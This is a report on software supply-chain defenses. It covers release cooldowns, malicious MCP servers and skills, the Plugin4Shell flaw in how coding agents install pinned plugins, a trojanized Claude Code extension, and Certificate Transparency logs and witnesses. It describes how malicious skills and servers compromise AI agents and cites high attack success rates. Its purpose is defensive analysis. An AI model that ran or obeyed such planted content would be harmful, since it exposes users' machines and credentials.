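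Many tools now offer a compromise between freezing a server's version and always running its newest code. They can apply a waiting period, often called a cooldown, and ignore a new release until it reaches a certain age. Renovate, a program that proposes dependency updates, introduced one in 2019 to keep projects from adopting releases that publishers soon withdrew. According to Tanaka and colleagues, npm, uv and others added similar features in 2025 and 2026 to protect against malicious releases.

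Researchers studied Dependabot, GitHub's update program, which made its waiting period for new releases generally available in July 2025. Of 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, 135 adopted the feature in its first ten months. Nearly two-thirds of those that set a general delay chose seven days. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could find one, but in 43 of those cases a warning from an automatic checking tool had prompted the change. Projects seem to accept the default advice without calculating how long a malicious release usually survives.

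Waiting seven days before installing a new release avoids many hijacked ones, because publishers who lose control of an account often notice within hours. On March 31, 2026, for example, attackers used a stolen npm account to publish versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package, that installed software for controlling the victim's computer. A project that waited a week would have had time to hear about the attack first.

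With postmark-mcp, the same delay would have been slightly too short. The harmful releases would have passed the delay on September 24, and the package was gone by September 25, so a user could still have been exposed for about a day. A two-week wait would have prevented this. Neither wait would have been long enough for event-stream and xz, which went unnoticed for five weeks or more. Waiting periods work best when an attack is noticed quickly, so they are weakest against patient attackers.

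They also depend on someone else finding the problem. If every user waited a week, fewer people would run a new release in its first days and notice that something was wrong. Security companies reduce this difficulty by scanning releases when they appear. Koi says its software flagged postmark-mcp as soon as 1.0.16 introduced the blind copy, but the public warnings came about eight days later. A waiting period has to be long enough for researchers to detect a problem, investigate it and publish a warning.

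The case for fast patching is that ordinary mistakes in legitimate software are far more common than malicious updates. Once developers publish a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, so every day of waiting leaves users open to a known attack. He et al. give the opposing argument that many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit, whereas malicious code can do damage as soon as it arrives.

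The two aims conflict less if a tool treats security fixes separately. Dependabot applies its waiting period to routine updates but not to updates that fix a vulnerability listed in GitHub's database. Because the exemption depends on the database entry, an attacker can't skip the wait just by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. But developers sometimes fix a flaw without reporting it, and those fixes are delayed too.

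Waiting still doesn't replace reading the changes. Docker, which runs a catalog of MCP servers, pins each server to a code commit and requires a review before changing the pin. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, examine the new code and label the risks, and a person makes the final decision. A reviewer who compared postmark-mcp 1.0.15 with 1.0.16 this way would have had one suspicious line to examine.

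### Servers that are malicious from the first version

A comparison only helps if there is a clean version to compare with. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) reported an npm package named mcp-server-github, which was meant to catch people looking for the official GitHub server. When npm installs it, a script sends out details about the user's computer. The company Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes a larger campaign of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or skills, and they appeared over 600 times in public AI registries and catalogs. A catalog listing is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked the code.

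The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two servers that the security company Apiiro discovered in November. Their stated purpose was to help traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster check their trading volume and reward points. When an agent started one of them on a Windows computer, the server ran one program that stole data and another that replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one belonging to the attackers. The 23 substitute addresses had received about $49,900, although Apiiro doesn't equate this with victims' losses.

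In Apiiro's test, the malware started before the agent called any tool, so asking the user to approve each call would have come too late. The attackers had made the projects look popular and active. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts, and a bot had written nearly all the code changes. One of the attackers' repositories came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make.

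A client that hashed these servers' tool definitions at the first connection would have found no change afterwards. Pinning the code to a commit would have preserved the program that fetched the malware but not the malware itself, which the server downloaded from the attackers' computers after it started and which they could replace at any time. Registry scanners had nothing to examine, because the attackers distributed the servers only through GitHub. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the operation had 36 repositories online when Apiiro reported it, and GitHub had removed 17 by November 26.

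## Plugins pinned to a commit: Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces for coding-agent plugins can work much like Docker's catalog of tool servers. A reviewer approves one exact version of the code, and users' machines are supposed to install only that version. In September 2026, researchers disclosed that four of the most widely used coding agents never checked that the version they installed was the approved one.

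### How a marketplace pins a plugin

A plugin's author usually keeps its code in a repository managed by git, the version-control program that most programmers use. Git identifies each commit, or saved state of the repository, by a 40-character hash of the files and their history. Pinning a plugin takes four steps:

1. A reviewer reads the plugin's code at one commit.
2. The marketplace records that commit's hash in the plugin's entry.
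3. The user's agent reads the entry, requests that commit from the repository and installs it.
4. When the author writes a new version, the reviewer reads the changes and replaces the hash. Agents with automatic updates then fetch the new commit.

A plugin's author can keep adding commits but cannot alter the approved one without changing its hash. A malicious edit should therefore not reach users until a reviewer accepts it.

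Red Hat (2026) warns that without a pin, a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment.

### Why marketplaces needed pins

Attackers have already used a delayed version of this trick. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zenity found on skills.sh, a public registry of skills. The attackers copied real skills under similar names, waited for downloads to accumulate, and then changed the copies to steal credentials.

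Repositories can also change hands. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on September 17, 2026, cites an earlier AIR study of 925 skills that were in use and that someone could hijack by taking over their repositories. AIR says this affected 134,000 agents, about 145 per skill. The company presents commit pins as the industry's answer to this kind of takeover.

The repository count deserves more confidence than the agent count, because a researcher can examine 925 repositories one at a time, while agents that run other people's skills do not normally report to anyone outside. AIR's summary of the study does not explain how the agents were counted. If the total came from a registry's installation counter, it has the same weakness as postmark-mcp's download count. Zenity warned of this problem with one family of malicious skills, which had 1.7 million installations but an unknown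 number of victims. AIR also writes that the skills "were hijacked", which could mean that attackers took them over or that its researchers showed this was possible.

AIR had a better basis for its count in another experiment, where it published a harmless fake skill that collected each user's email address. It reported that the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* adds that every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill as safe. All these results favor AIR commercially, because it sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons. Its Plugin4Shell disclosure recommends both by stating that their customers were not affected.

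### The check that four agents left out

Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of AIR found the flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent read the correct hash from the marketplace and requested that commit from git, but did not check that the files on disk belonged to it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report a normal installation at the pinned commit. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, but a later step could put other files in place.

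The agents never calculated or looked up the hash of what they had installed, so the attacker did not have to break the hash. The reviewer's work and the marketplace's entry were both correct. A public log of every pin would also have been correct, but it would have recorded a commit that the victim's machine was not running.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim does nothing. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, a guide in German, adds that automatic updates must be on. Claude Code leaves them off by default for third-party marketplaces, so many users there would have received the malicious code only when they next installed or updated the plugin themselves. An attacker also needed control of a repository whose plugin the victim used. AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" refers to agents that had the flaw, a much larger group than those an attacker could reach.

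Once the wrong code arrives, the model offers little protection. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6 to 74% of the time on Qwen Code, another coding agent. Plugins can also contain ordinary programs, which run without involving the model.

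### The repair, and who has made it

The fix is to compare the hash of the commit on disk with the pinned hash. Suppose the marketplace has pinned a commit whose hash begins 4f2a. The agent requests that commit, as before, then checks which commit is now on disk. If its hash begins 9c81, the agent stops and discards the files. Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), a report for The Next Web, describes this as a one-line fix.

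| Agent | Maker | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | No fix as of September 21, 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Google | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

*Plugin4Shell* (2026), an October 6 guide from Digital Matters, lists the same two fixed versions and still treats the flaw as only partly fixed. Sakis concludes that users of the other two agents can only reduce their exposure. Turning off automatic plugin updates is one way to do this, but the first installation remains exposed.

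The marketplace cannot make the comparison for the agent, because the files reach the user's machine after the marketplace's role has ended. It can only reduce the opportunities for an attack. AIR notes that a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub. That would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it would not protect Gemini CLI.

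AIR says that no marketplace can fix the flaw, but also that customers of its own marketplace were safe. Both can be true if a marketplace stores its own copy of each reviewed plugin and sends users there, because the plugin's author then does not control the repository the agent contacts. The agent still does not check what it receives, so the user depends entirely on whoever can write to the marketplace's copy.

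The same weakness can appear wherever one program records a pin and another is supposed to enforce it. In Corelight's test, the installer ignored an existing lock file. Users can test whether a pin works by deliberately supplying code that doesn't match it, on a machine where that is harmless, and seeing whether the installation fails.

Comparing commits at installation also does not detect later changes to the files. Samy proposes a check called Seal, which records the SHA-256 hash of every file in a plugin when the user reviews it. Before each load, Seal hashes the files again and refuses the plugin if someone has changed, added or removed one. This would have stopped Plugin4Shell for users who had already reviewed their copy, regardless of which files git delivered. However, malware that already has the user's permissions may be able to rewrite the list of hashes. Like a commit pin, Seal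 also misses code that the plugin downloads while running, such as an MCP server started by a command that doesn't specify a version.

### A false Claude Code release in Cursor's marketplace

Six weeks after the Plugin4Shell disclosure, an attacker used a marketplace itself to deliver malicious code. Cursor runs a marketplace of extensions for its code editor, including Anthropic's extension for using Claude Code inside the editor. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, on October 29, 2026, the marketplace offered a version of this extension, 2.1.313, that Anthropic had not made.

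OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) compared the package with the normal one and found that the attacker had added 66 lines at the start of a single file. The rest of the package, including Anthropic's own program, was genuine. Hall's *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (2026) explains that the added lines ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, so the user did not have to open the extension or type anything. The new lines collected details about the computer, added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in, and tried to open a lasting connection through which the attacker could control the machine.

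Errors in the malicious code limited the harm. Cursor says the attempt to turn on remote login would fail unless the editor was running with administrator rights, which is rare. Hall, whose company Phorion sells security monitoring for Macs, found the same kind of bug but notes that the back door would work if the Mac's owner had already turned on remote login. Cursor later had the hosting company take the attacker's server offline.

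#### Who published it

The first reports disagreed about where the package came from. OpenSourceMalware said it was on Open VSX, an independent registry that serves several editors, and described the official extension as compromised, but acknowledged that it had not established where the files it examined came from. Hall found the package in Cursor's marketplace, and Cursor confirmed this. Cursor said it had no evidence that the attack had affected Anthropic's official distribution.

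The listing carried Anthropic's name, but the owner's name on a listing proves little about a particular upload. According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), Cursor's investigation found that the attacker had used a stolen marketplace credential. The attacker first got into a store of old coding-agent session records, mostly from 2025, through an access key held by Fireworks AI, a company that Cursor used to train and run models. Some of those records still contained passwords and keys, which the attacker used to enter further Cursor systems. Cursor said that less than 0.05% of users had session records exposed.

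#### How long it was available

The notice gives a window from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, roughly eleven hours. Cursor estimated that at most 5,000 users received the package, which Maguire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Affects Up to 5,000 Cursor Users*, describes as an initial figure. CyberSec24 was still reporting that figure in mid-November. If the estimate is right, the package reached up to 450 users an hour on average, so an earlier alarm would have spared many people. Cursor removed the package, shut down the marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. It reported that no other extension had been altered.

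The next day Cursor corrected its account. The updated version, available in Japanese as *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, lists two malicious releases, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, and gives hashes for the Windows and Mac files of each. The first notice had given only two hashes, and only one of them appears in the corrected list, under 2.1.312 instead of 2.1.313. A company that searched its computers for those two hashes on the first day would have missed three of the four files. Searching inside the files for the attacker's key label, which both notices also recommend, would have found all four.

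#### Which checks applied

Neither notice mentions a pin or a publisher's signature that the packages had to match. The packages ran although Anthropic had not made them, so the editor cannot have required a valid signature from a key that only Anthropic held. If the marketplace signed extensions itself, its signature would have shown only that a package came through the marketplace, as these did.

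The commit pins that plugin marketplaces use had no role, because an editor extension arrives as a finished package, not as a commit from a repository. Pinning a version number would have protected users who stayed on an older release, but it might have been useless to anyone who chose 2.1.313. Hall reports that releases with that number were also removed from npm and Microsoft's extension marketplace, apparently as a precaution. This suggests that the same number referred to a genuine package in one place and a malicious one in another. Users could have told them apart with a hash obtained from Anthropic.

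Waiting a day before accepting a new release would have avoided both packages, since Cursor withdrew them within hours. Delay would have been less effective against postmark-mcp.

The user's editor could not recognize the false release, but Anthropic could, because it knew which packages it had built. Cursor's marketplace displayed the release publicly under Anthropic's name for all eleven hours. If Anthropic had received an automatic notice of every release published under its name in any marketplace, it could have objected within minutes.

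## Certificate Transparency: how a public log exposes a changed or hidden entry

Website owners have had automatic notice of this kind for more than a decade through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates identifying websites. An owner can search the logs for certificates it never requested. The system's designers also faced a problem that pins don't solve, because a pin cannot show whether other clients received something different. To find out, people need a record that anyone can read and a way to confirm they are all reading the same one.

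### The DigiNotar breach

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the website sends a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to its public key. Companies called certificate authorities sign these files. A browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its built-in list, and each of those authorities can generally vouch for any website.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. One of them, dated July 10, covered every address under google.com, and someone used it to intercept Gmail connections. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July but did not announce it. The public learned of the Google certificate seven weeks after it was issued, when a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google help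 forum about a warning in Chrome. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt in September.

Chrome showed the warning because Google had built into it a list, or pin, of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Users of other browsers saw no warning, and most other websites had no pin. Nobody outside DigiNotar could look up which certificates it had signed.

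Google's engineers responded by designing a public record of certificates. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes logs to which anyone can submit a certificate, and browsers that reject any certificate without evidence of logging. Under this system, browsers would have rejected the intruder's Google certificate unless it was logged, and logging it would have made it visible to Google within about a day. Google would still have had to check the logs or pay a monitoring service to check them.

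### A tree of hashes

If the log were an ordinary list on a website, its operator could delete an embarrassing entry and nobody could prove it. Certificate Transparency prevents this with a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the hashes of all entries into a single hash. For a log with eight certificates, d0 to d7, the tree looks like this:

```
                   root
             /              \
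         h0123              h4567
        /     \            /     \
      h01     h23        h45     h67
      / \     / \        / \     / \
    h0  h1  h2  h3     h4  h5  h6  h7
```

Each hash in the bottom row, called a leaf hash, is the SHA-256 hash of a zero byte followed by one entry. Each hash in the rows above is the SHA-256 hash of a byte with the value one, followed by the two hashes below. The different starting bytes stop an attacker from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. If the operator alters d2, then h2, h23, h0123 and the root all change.

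The operator regularly signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed statement, called the signed tree head, commits the operator to every entry in the log and their order.

### Inclusion proofs

Suppose a client holds certificate d5 and a signed tree head for eight entries. To prove that d5 is in the log, the log server supplies three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The client then does the following:

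1. It calculates h5 from the certificate itself.
2. It combines h4 and h5 to get h45.
3. It combines h45 and h67 to get h4567.
4. It combines h0123 and h4567 to get the root, and compares this with the root in the signed tree head.

If the two roots match, d5 is in the log. To fake a proof for a missing certificate, the operator would have to find other values that produce the same root, which SHA-256 makes impractical.

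An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root, so doubling the size of the log adds only one hash. A billion entries fit in a tree with 30 levels, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. The proof for any entry then needs at most 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, whereas a list of all the leaf hashes would take 32 gigabytes.

A log protects a client only if the client carries out every check. The programming language Go has a similar log for its packages, and Go's tools download the log's tree in blocks of hashes called tiles. Until August 2026, these tools did not check every tile against the level above it. According to OSV's *GO-2026-6179* (2026), a malicious proxy (a server that relays packages) could forge up to two tiles and make the tools accept a package with altered contents. As with Plugin4Shell, the flaw was in the client's check rather than in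 the record.

### Consistency proofs

A client that saved a tree head last week also needs to know that the operator hasn't rewritten the older entries since. Suppose the log had six entries then and has eight now. The older root was the hash of h0123 and h45. To prove consistency, the log server supplies h0123, h45 and h67. The client hashes h0123 with h45 and checks that the result matches the root it saved. It then hashes h45 with h67, hashes h0123 with that result, and checks that it gets the new root.

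Because the client uses the same h0123 in both calculations, the operator cannot have changed any of the first four entries in the meantime. Replacing d2 would change h0123, so no single value would produce both roots. In the same way, h45 shows that d4 and d5 are unchanged. If the older tree had four entries, the proof would need only one hash, h4567. For a log with a billion entries, Laurie and colleagues' formula gives a maximum of 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

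The two proofs let a client check a log without downloading it. They show that the log this client sees contains a certificate and has only been appended to, but not that anyone else sees the same log.

### A promise to include, and what browsers check

In practice, browsers do not ask for either proof when they open a page. In the original design, a log server adds entries in batches. Certificate authorities do not want to wait, so the server immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, the operator's promise to include the certificate within a fixed time called the maximum merge delay. The authority usually submits a draft certificate first so that it can put the promises inside the final version. Laurie and colleagues treat a wrongly issued draft as seriously as a wrongly issued certificate, so an authority cannot excuse the draft as a test.

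The merge delay gives an attacker time to use a false certificate before any log shows it. Older logs commonly allowed a delay of up to 86,400 seconds, or one day. In 2023 Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, proposed a newer type of log that gives each entry its place in the tree before returning the promise and publishes the tree as tiles, which are inexpensive to serve. Let's Encrypt (2025), a large nonprofit certificate authority, adopted this design when it decided to retire its older logs, and says the design eliminates the merge delay. Chrome still allows a delay of up to one minute because, as DeBlasio (2025) explains in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, a log server could assign an entry its place and publish it slightly later.

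Chrome checks the promises and their signatures. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one, and at least two of the logs must have different operators. A certificate that doesn't meet these requirements fails the check. Comments in Mozilla's Firefox source code describe the browser's rules as based on Chrome's and very similar to Apple's.

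An attacker who wants to hide a false certificate therefore needs false promises from at least two log operators, or their stolen keys. Chrome's policy was stricter until April 2022, when it stopped requiring every certificate to be in at least one log run by Google (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy*). Chrome also stops requiring promises if it has not received a fresh list of logs for 70 days.

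A browser could close the gap by checking that the entry is in the log, but asking a log server about a certificate reveals which website the user is visiting. In *SoK*, a review of methods for checking promises privately, Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues (2022) found that most browsers skip the check for this reason.

### Split views

A dishonest operator can keep two trees. Suppose the public tree's last entry, d7, is an ordinary certificate, while a second tree has a false Google certificate in that place. The operator signs both heads and shows the second tree only to the victim. The victim's client could get a valid inclusion proof for the false certificate. It could also get valid consistency proofs later, because the operator keeps adding to the second tree. Google would find nothing wrong in the public tree. A thief with the log's signing key could do the same.

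The operator cannot merge the two trees, because they disagree about d7 and no consistency proof can connect them. To hide this, the operator must keep showing the victim's client the second tree, and the client must never compare signed heads with anyone. A comparison would reveal two heads with the same size but different roots. Anyone can verify the operator's signature on both, so the pair is proof of cheating that the operator cannot deny.

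The evidence is weaker when the tree heads have different sizes, because someone must then ask the log server for a consistency proof. The server cannot produce one, but it can return an error or not answer. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), in *Gossiping in CT*, point out that this looks the same as a network fault. They also describe a simpler form of cheating, in which the operator signs a promise to log a certificate, never adds it to any tree, and answers every question about it with an error.

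### Gossip between browsers and websites

Laurie and colleagues recommended that clients exchange tree heads, a practice called gossip, but left the method to a later document. The hard part was finding a way for millions of browsers to do this without revealing their users' browsing habits or needing a separate network.

*Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) uses websites to pass tree heads between browsers. A browser sends the largest tree head it has with an ordinary page request, and the website returns the largest one it has. If the sizes differ, each side requests a consistency proof from the log server. Other browsers that visit the site then receive the same head. In a second version, each message also carries a consistency proof, which avoids most requests to the log server.

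The researchers simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with 0.1% of internet users (about 2.5 million) gossiping. Of the 5,107 popular websites they examined, the 287 that already sent every visitor to an encrypted connection also took part. The first version added log queries equal to 8.58% of the gossiping users' encrypted connections, and the second added only 0.0058%. With the second version, 70% of gossiping browsers held a tree head less than a day old at any time, and 64% still did when google.com was the only participating website.

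These results show that gossip could spread recent heads with little overhead. The simulation did not include an attack, and the researchers acknowledge that the spread of heads doesn't directly measure how well the system would catch one. They argue that a country intercepting its citizens' traffic would probably be exposed when one gossiping user traveled abroad and connected to a participating site. To expose an attack, a single victim must reach an honest participating website, either while the attacker controls the victim's connection or after the attack ends.

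Nordberg and colleagues prepared a more detailed plan for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes internet standards. It combined three methods:

- A browser stores the certificates and promises it receives from a website and returns them on later visits. An interceptor who has since gone away can't stop them from reaching the real site, which passes them to auditors. The site learns nothing new, because it already knows who visited.
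- Browsers and auditors leave tree heads at participating websites and collect the ones that others left.
- Users who trust a particular organization with their browsing history, such as an employer, send it everything directly.

*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposed that routers and similar devices, instead of browsers, collect the unencrypted tree heads that pass through them. An attacker would then have to deceive every user behind those devices in the same way.

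### Why browsers did not adopt gossip

None of these designs became a normal part of browsing, and the draft by Nordberg and colleagues expired in July 2018. One obstacle was that website owners would have had to install and configure software and store data that mainly protects other people. The draft estimates that this data would take up 732 megabytes on a server with 10,000 domains. According to *Think Global, Act Local* (2020), the most serious weakness of Chuat and colleagues' approach is the number of websites that would have to change. The router proposal would have required changes to networks instead.

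Privacy was another problem. Every user should have the same tree head, but a log operator could give one person a unique head, and any website that received it from that person's browser could recognize the visitor. Nordberg and colleagues proposed that browsers ignore heads more than 14 days old and logs that issue more than one an hour, which leaves 14 × 24 = 336 usable heads per log. However, a browser that trusts 20 logs carries a combination of heads, so two cooperating websites could still give a visitor an unusual combination and look for it later. Nordberg and colleagues could not calculate how well such tracking would work without data from real use.

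Returning promises is even riskier, since each one is tied to a particular website. The draft lets browsers send them only to that website or a trusted auditor. But a malicious site can throw them away, and few people would agree to give an auditor their browsing history.

### How likely random reports are to expose a false log

Suppose an operator shows a false log to one client in 1,000, and 1,000 clients chosen at random report the tree heads they have seen to the same place. The chance that none of them saw the false log is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the reports expose the operator about 63% of the time. With 3,000 reporters, the chance of exposure rises to 95%.

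Random reports help much less against an attack on one person. If the log has a million clients and the operator deceives only one, there is a one in 1,000 chance that 1,000 random reporters include the victim. Half a million clients would have to report to give an even chance. Even if the victim does report, an attacker who controls the victim's connection may be able to block the report.

### Chrome's sampling

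Google chose random checks that its own servers carry out. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) announced a plan to extend them from users who had chosen Enhanced Safe Browsing, Chrome's strongest protection, to nearly everyone. In the discussion *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (Wang, 2022), DeBlasio later described what Chrome sends for each group of users. Chrome checks a small sample of connections. For users with Enhanced Safe Browsing, it sends Google the certificate, its promises and the website's name. By default, it first asks Google about one promise in a disguised form, and sends the details only if Google should know the promise but does not. It sends nothing for users who have turned off Safe Browsing.

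*Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024) reports, based on information from Chrome's engineers, that Chrome samples one connection in 10,000 for auditing. With the default settings, a browser skips 1,024 very common promises from logs and can send at most three full reports in its lifetime, so most users' browsers make few checks or none.

Because Google compares the promise with its own copies of the logs, this method can catch both a broken promise and a split view. It has caught real failures, such as when the log Sabre 2025h1 did not include entries in time. It would probably catch interception on DigiNotar's scale. If 300,000 Chrome users each made one connection with a hidden certificate, Chrome would sample about 30 of those connections. However, an attacker that controls a country's network might block the reports. If a single victim made 100 such connections, Chrome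 would have about a 1% chance of sampling any of them. DeBlasio said in the same discussion that the system works for monitoring logs for unintended faults but is not effective against a targeted attack.

Even this small sample reduces users' privacy somewhat. To hide which certificate it is checking, Chrome sends only part of the promise's hash, which many certificates share. But Lehmkuhl, a doctoral student at MIT, noted that over 95% of page visits go to the million most popular websites, and calculated that Google could therefore usually narrow the certificate down to two. DeBlasio agreed that the team had overlooked this but considered the privacy loss small, since the checks are rare and carry no login details. However, he would not raise the sampling rate under the current scheme, and the rate would have to rise by several orders of magnitude to make a real difference.

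Lehmkuhl suggested checking rarely visited sites more often. If Chrome kept its present rate for 95% of checks and raised it to one in 2,500 for the rest, it would make about 15% more checks in total and check the least popular sites four times as often. He also suggested private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of looking up an item in a database without revealing which one. This might allow frequent checks of popular sites, which would protect individual victims there.

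Google also checks the logs directly. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes Monologue, a program that tests in near real time whether logs are available, include their certificates and remain consistent. Monologue cannot expose a split view by itself, because a dishonest operator would show Google the public tree.

### Witness cosigning

Gossip finds a split view only after a client has accepted it. Witnesses can make the client reject it. A witness is an independent party that signs a tree head only after checking that it extends the last head it signed for that log. The process has four steps:

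1. The log server sends the witness a new tree head and a consistency proof from the witness's last saved head.
2. The witness checks the proof, saves the new head and returns its own signature, called a cosignature.
3. The log server collects cosignatures from several witnesses and supplies them with the inclusion proof.
4. The client checks the inclusion proof and the log's signature, then counts the cosignatures from witnesses it trusts. If there are too few, it rejects the entry.

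In the example of the two eight-entry trees, a witness that has signed the public head will not sign the false one, because no consistency proof connects them. The client doesn't contact anyone, so it reveals nothing about its user, and a network attacker has no report to block. The witness also does little work, since it stores one head per log and never reads the entries.

Ewa Syta and colleagues developed this idea in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2016), which introduced the CoSi system. Its witnesses, arranged in a tree, combine their signatures into one compact signature. In tests, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in under two seconds. With that many witnesses, an attacker would have to corrupt a large group of organizations to deceive one victim.

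Sigsum, an open-source log for signed checksums, uses a smaller number of named witnesses. Its developers describe cosigning as a proactive gossip protocol built into the log. According to Sigsum's *Getting started*, a publisher who submits a file's checksum gets a proof in about ten seconds, and users can check the proof offline.

### How many witnesses a client should require

Suppose a client trusts five witnesses and requires cosignatures from four. To support two conflicting trees, known as a split view, the operator needs eight cosignatures in total. Five witnesses signing one tree each would supply only five, so at least three must dishonestly sign both. In general, with n witnesses and a threshold of k, a split view requires at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses.

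| Cosignatures required (of 5) | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

A threshold of two gives no protection, since the operator can show one tree to two honest witnesses and the other tree to two more. Requiring all five gives the most protection, but one broken witness would stop clients from accepting new entries. Four is a reasonable compromise if the witnesses are reliable.

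The calculation assumes that everyone uses the same five witnesses. If a victim's client relies on one group of witnesses and the people who read the log rely on another, the operator can show each group a different tree, even if every witness follows the rules. Shared settings reduce this risk. Sigsum has added named policies, which let users choose a ready-made trust policy by name instead of writing their own (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*).

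It also assumes that the witnesses fail independently. Five witnesses that belong to one company, run on one cloud service or use the same faulty program may offer little more protection than one. An organization that runs both a log and a witness should not count as a witness for its own log. A witness also has to store its last head. If its operator resets it, the witness has nothing to compare the next head with and may unknowingly sign a false tree.

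Meeting the threshold does not show that an entry is legitimate, or even that anyone can read it. An operator could obtain cosignatures for a tree but refuse to publish one of its entries. Laurie and colleagues advise anyone monitoring a log to treat entries that remain unavailable for a long time as misbehavior.

### Deployment in 2026

According to DigiCert (2026), a large certificate authority, Chrome's rules required authorities to log every certificate for public websites by June 15, 2026. Previously, an authority could leave a certificate unlogged without breaking the rules, although Chrome would reject that certificate.

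The newer tile-based logs are also spreading. When Chrome began to accept them in 2025, it required one promise from an older log as a precaution. DeBlasio (2025) reported in *Discussion* that Chrome had approved new logs from three operators by November, and he proposed dropping the requirement. The mid-2026 version of Google's policy no longer includes it. Logs that publish entries within a minute leave an attacker far less time than logs that can take up to a day.

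Witnesses are at an earlier stage. Several log projects, including Sigsum, have agreed on a common protocol, so one witness can serve logs of different designs. A public list at witness-network.org tells witnesses which logs to follow. But most of the witnesses on offer are for testing:

- Google's page, as of April 2026, lists a development witness and a staging witness, which is a rehearsal version of the final service. Google was still preparing a production witness. It warns that it may reset the development witness without notice.
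- IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* also lists a testing witness and a staging witness. The company promises to support the testing one until December 2029.
- Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness that runs in the same process as the company's staging certificate logs and on the same machine as its production ones. Geomys warns that users may well encounter bugs.

All three also run certificate logs, so the witnesses are less independent of the logs than they are in theory. Browsers do not yet require cosignatures on the certificate logs they use today, so split-view protection for ordinary web certificates still consists mainly of the two-operator rule and Chrome's sampling.

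Quantum-resistant certificates may change this. Quantum computers could eventually break the signatures that websites use now, and the replacement signatures are much larger. According to slides on Transparency.dev, a site for developers of such logs, using one of them, ML-DSA-44, without other changes would make log entries 8.3 times larger. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a program to solve this problem in Chrome with Merkle Tree Certificates, in which the certificate authority keeps the log itself. The authority adds a certificate to its log, signs the tree head, and collects cosignatures from witnesses and from mirrors, which keep full copies of the log. The browser then receives evidence that the certificate is already in the log, instead of a promise to add it.

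Because mirrors store the entries, an authority would also find it hard to log a certificate and withhold its contents. But at first the authorities will run the mirrors for one another, so the arrangement again depends on how independent they are. Clements (2026) announced in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that organizations could apply from July 2026 to have test cosigners included in Chrome.

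## Logged but unnoticed: the 1.1.1.1 certificates and the false BoltDB package

A public log protects a website's owner only if somebody checks it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs certificate logs and alerts its customers when a certificate for one of their sites looks wrong. In September 2025, it learned from people outside the company that another company had been issuing certificates for one of Cloudflare's own addresses for a year and a half.

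### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

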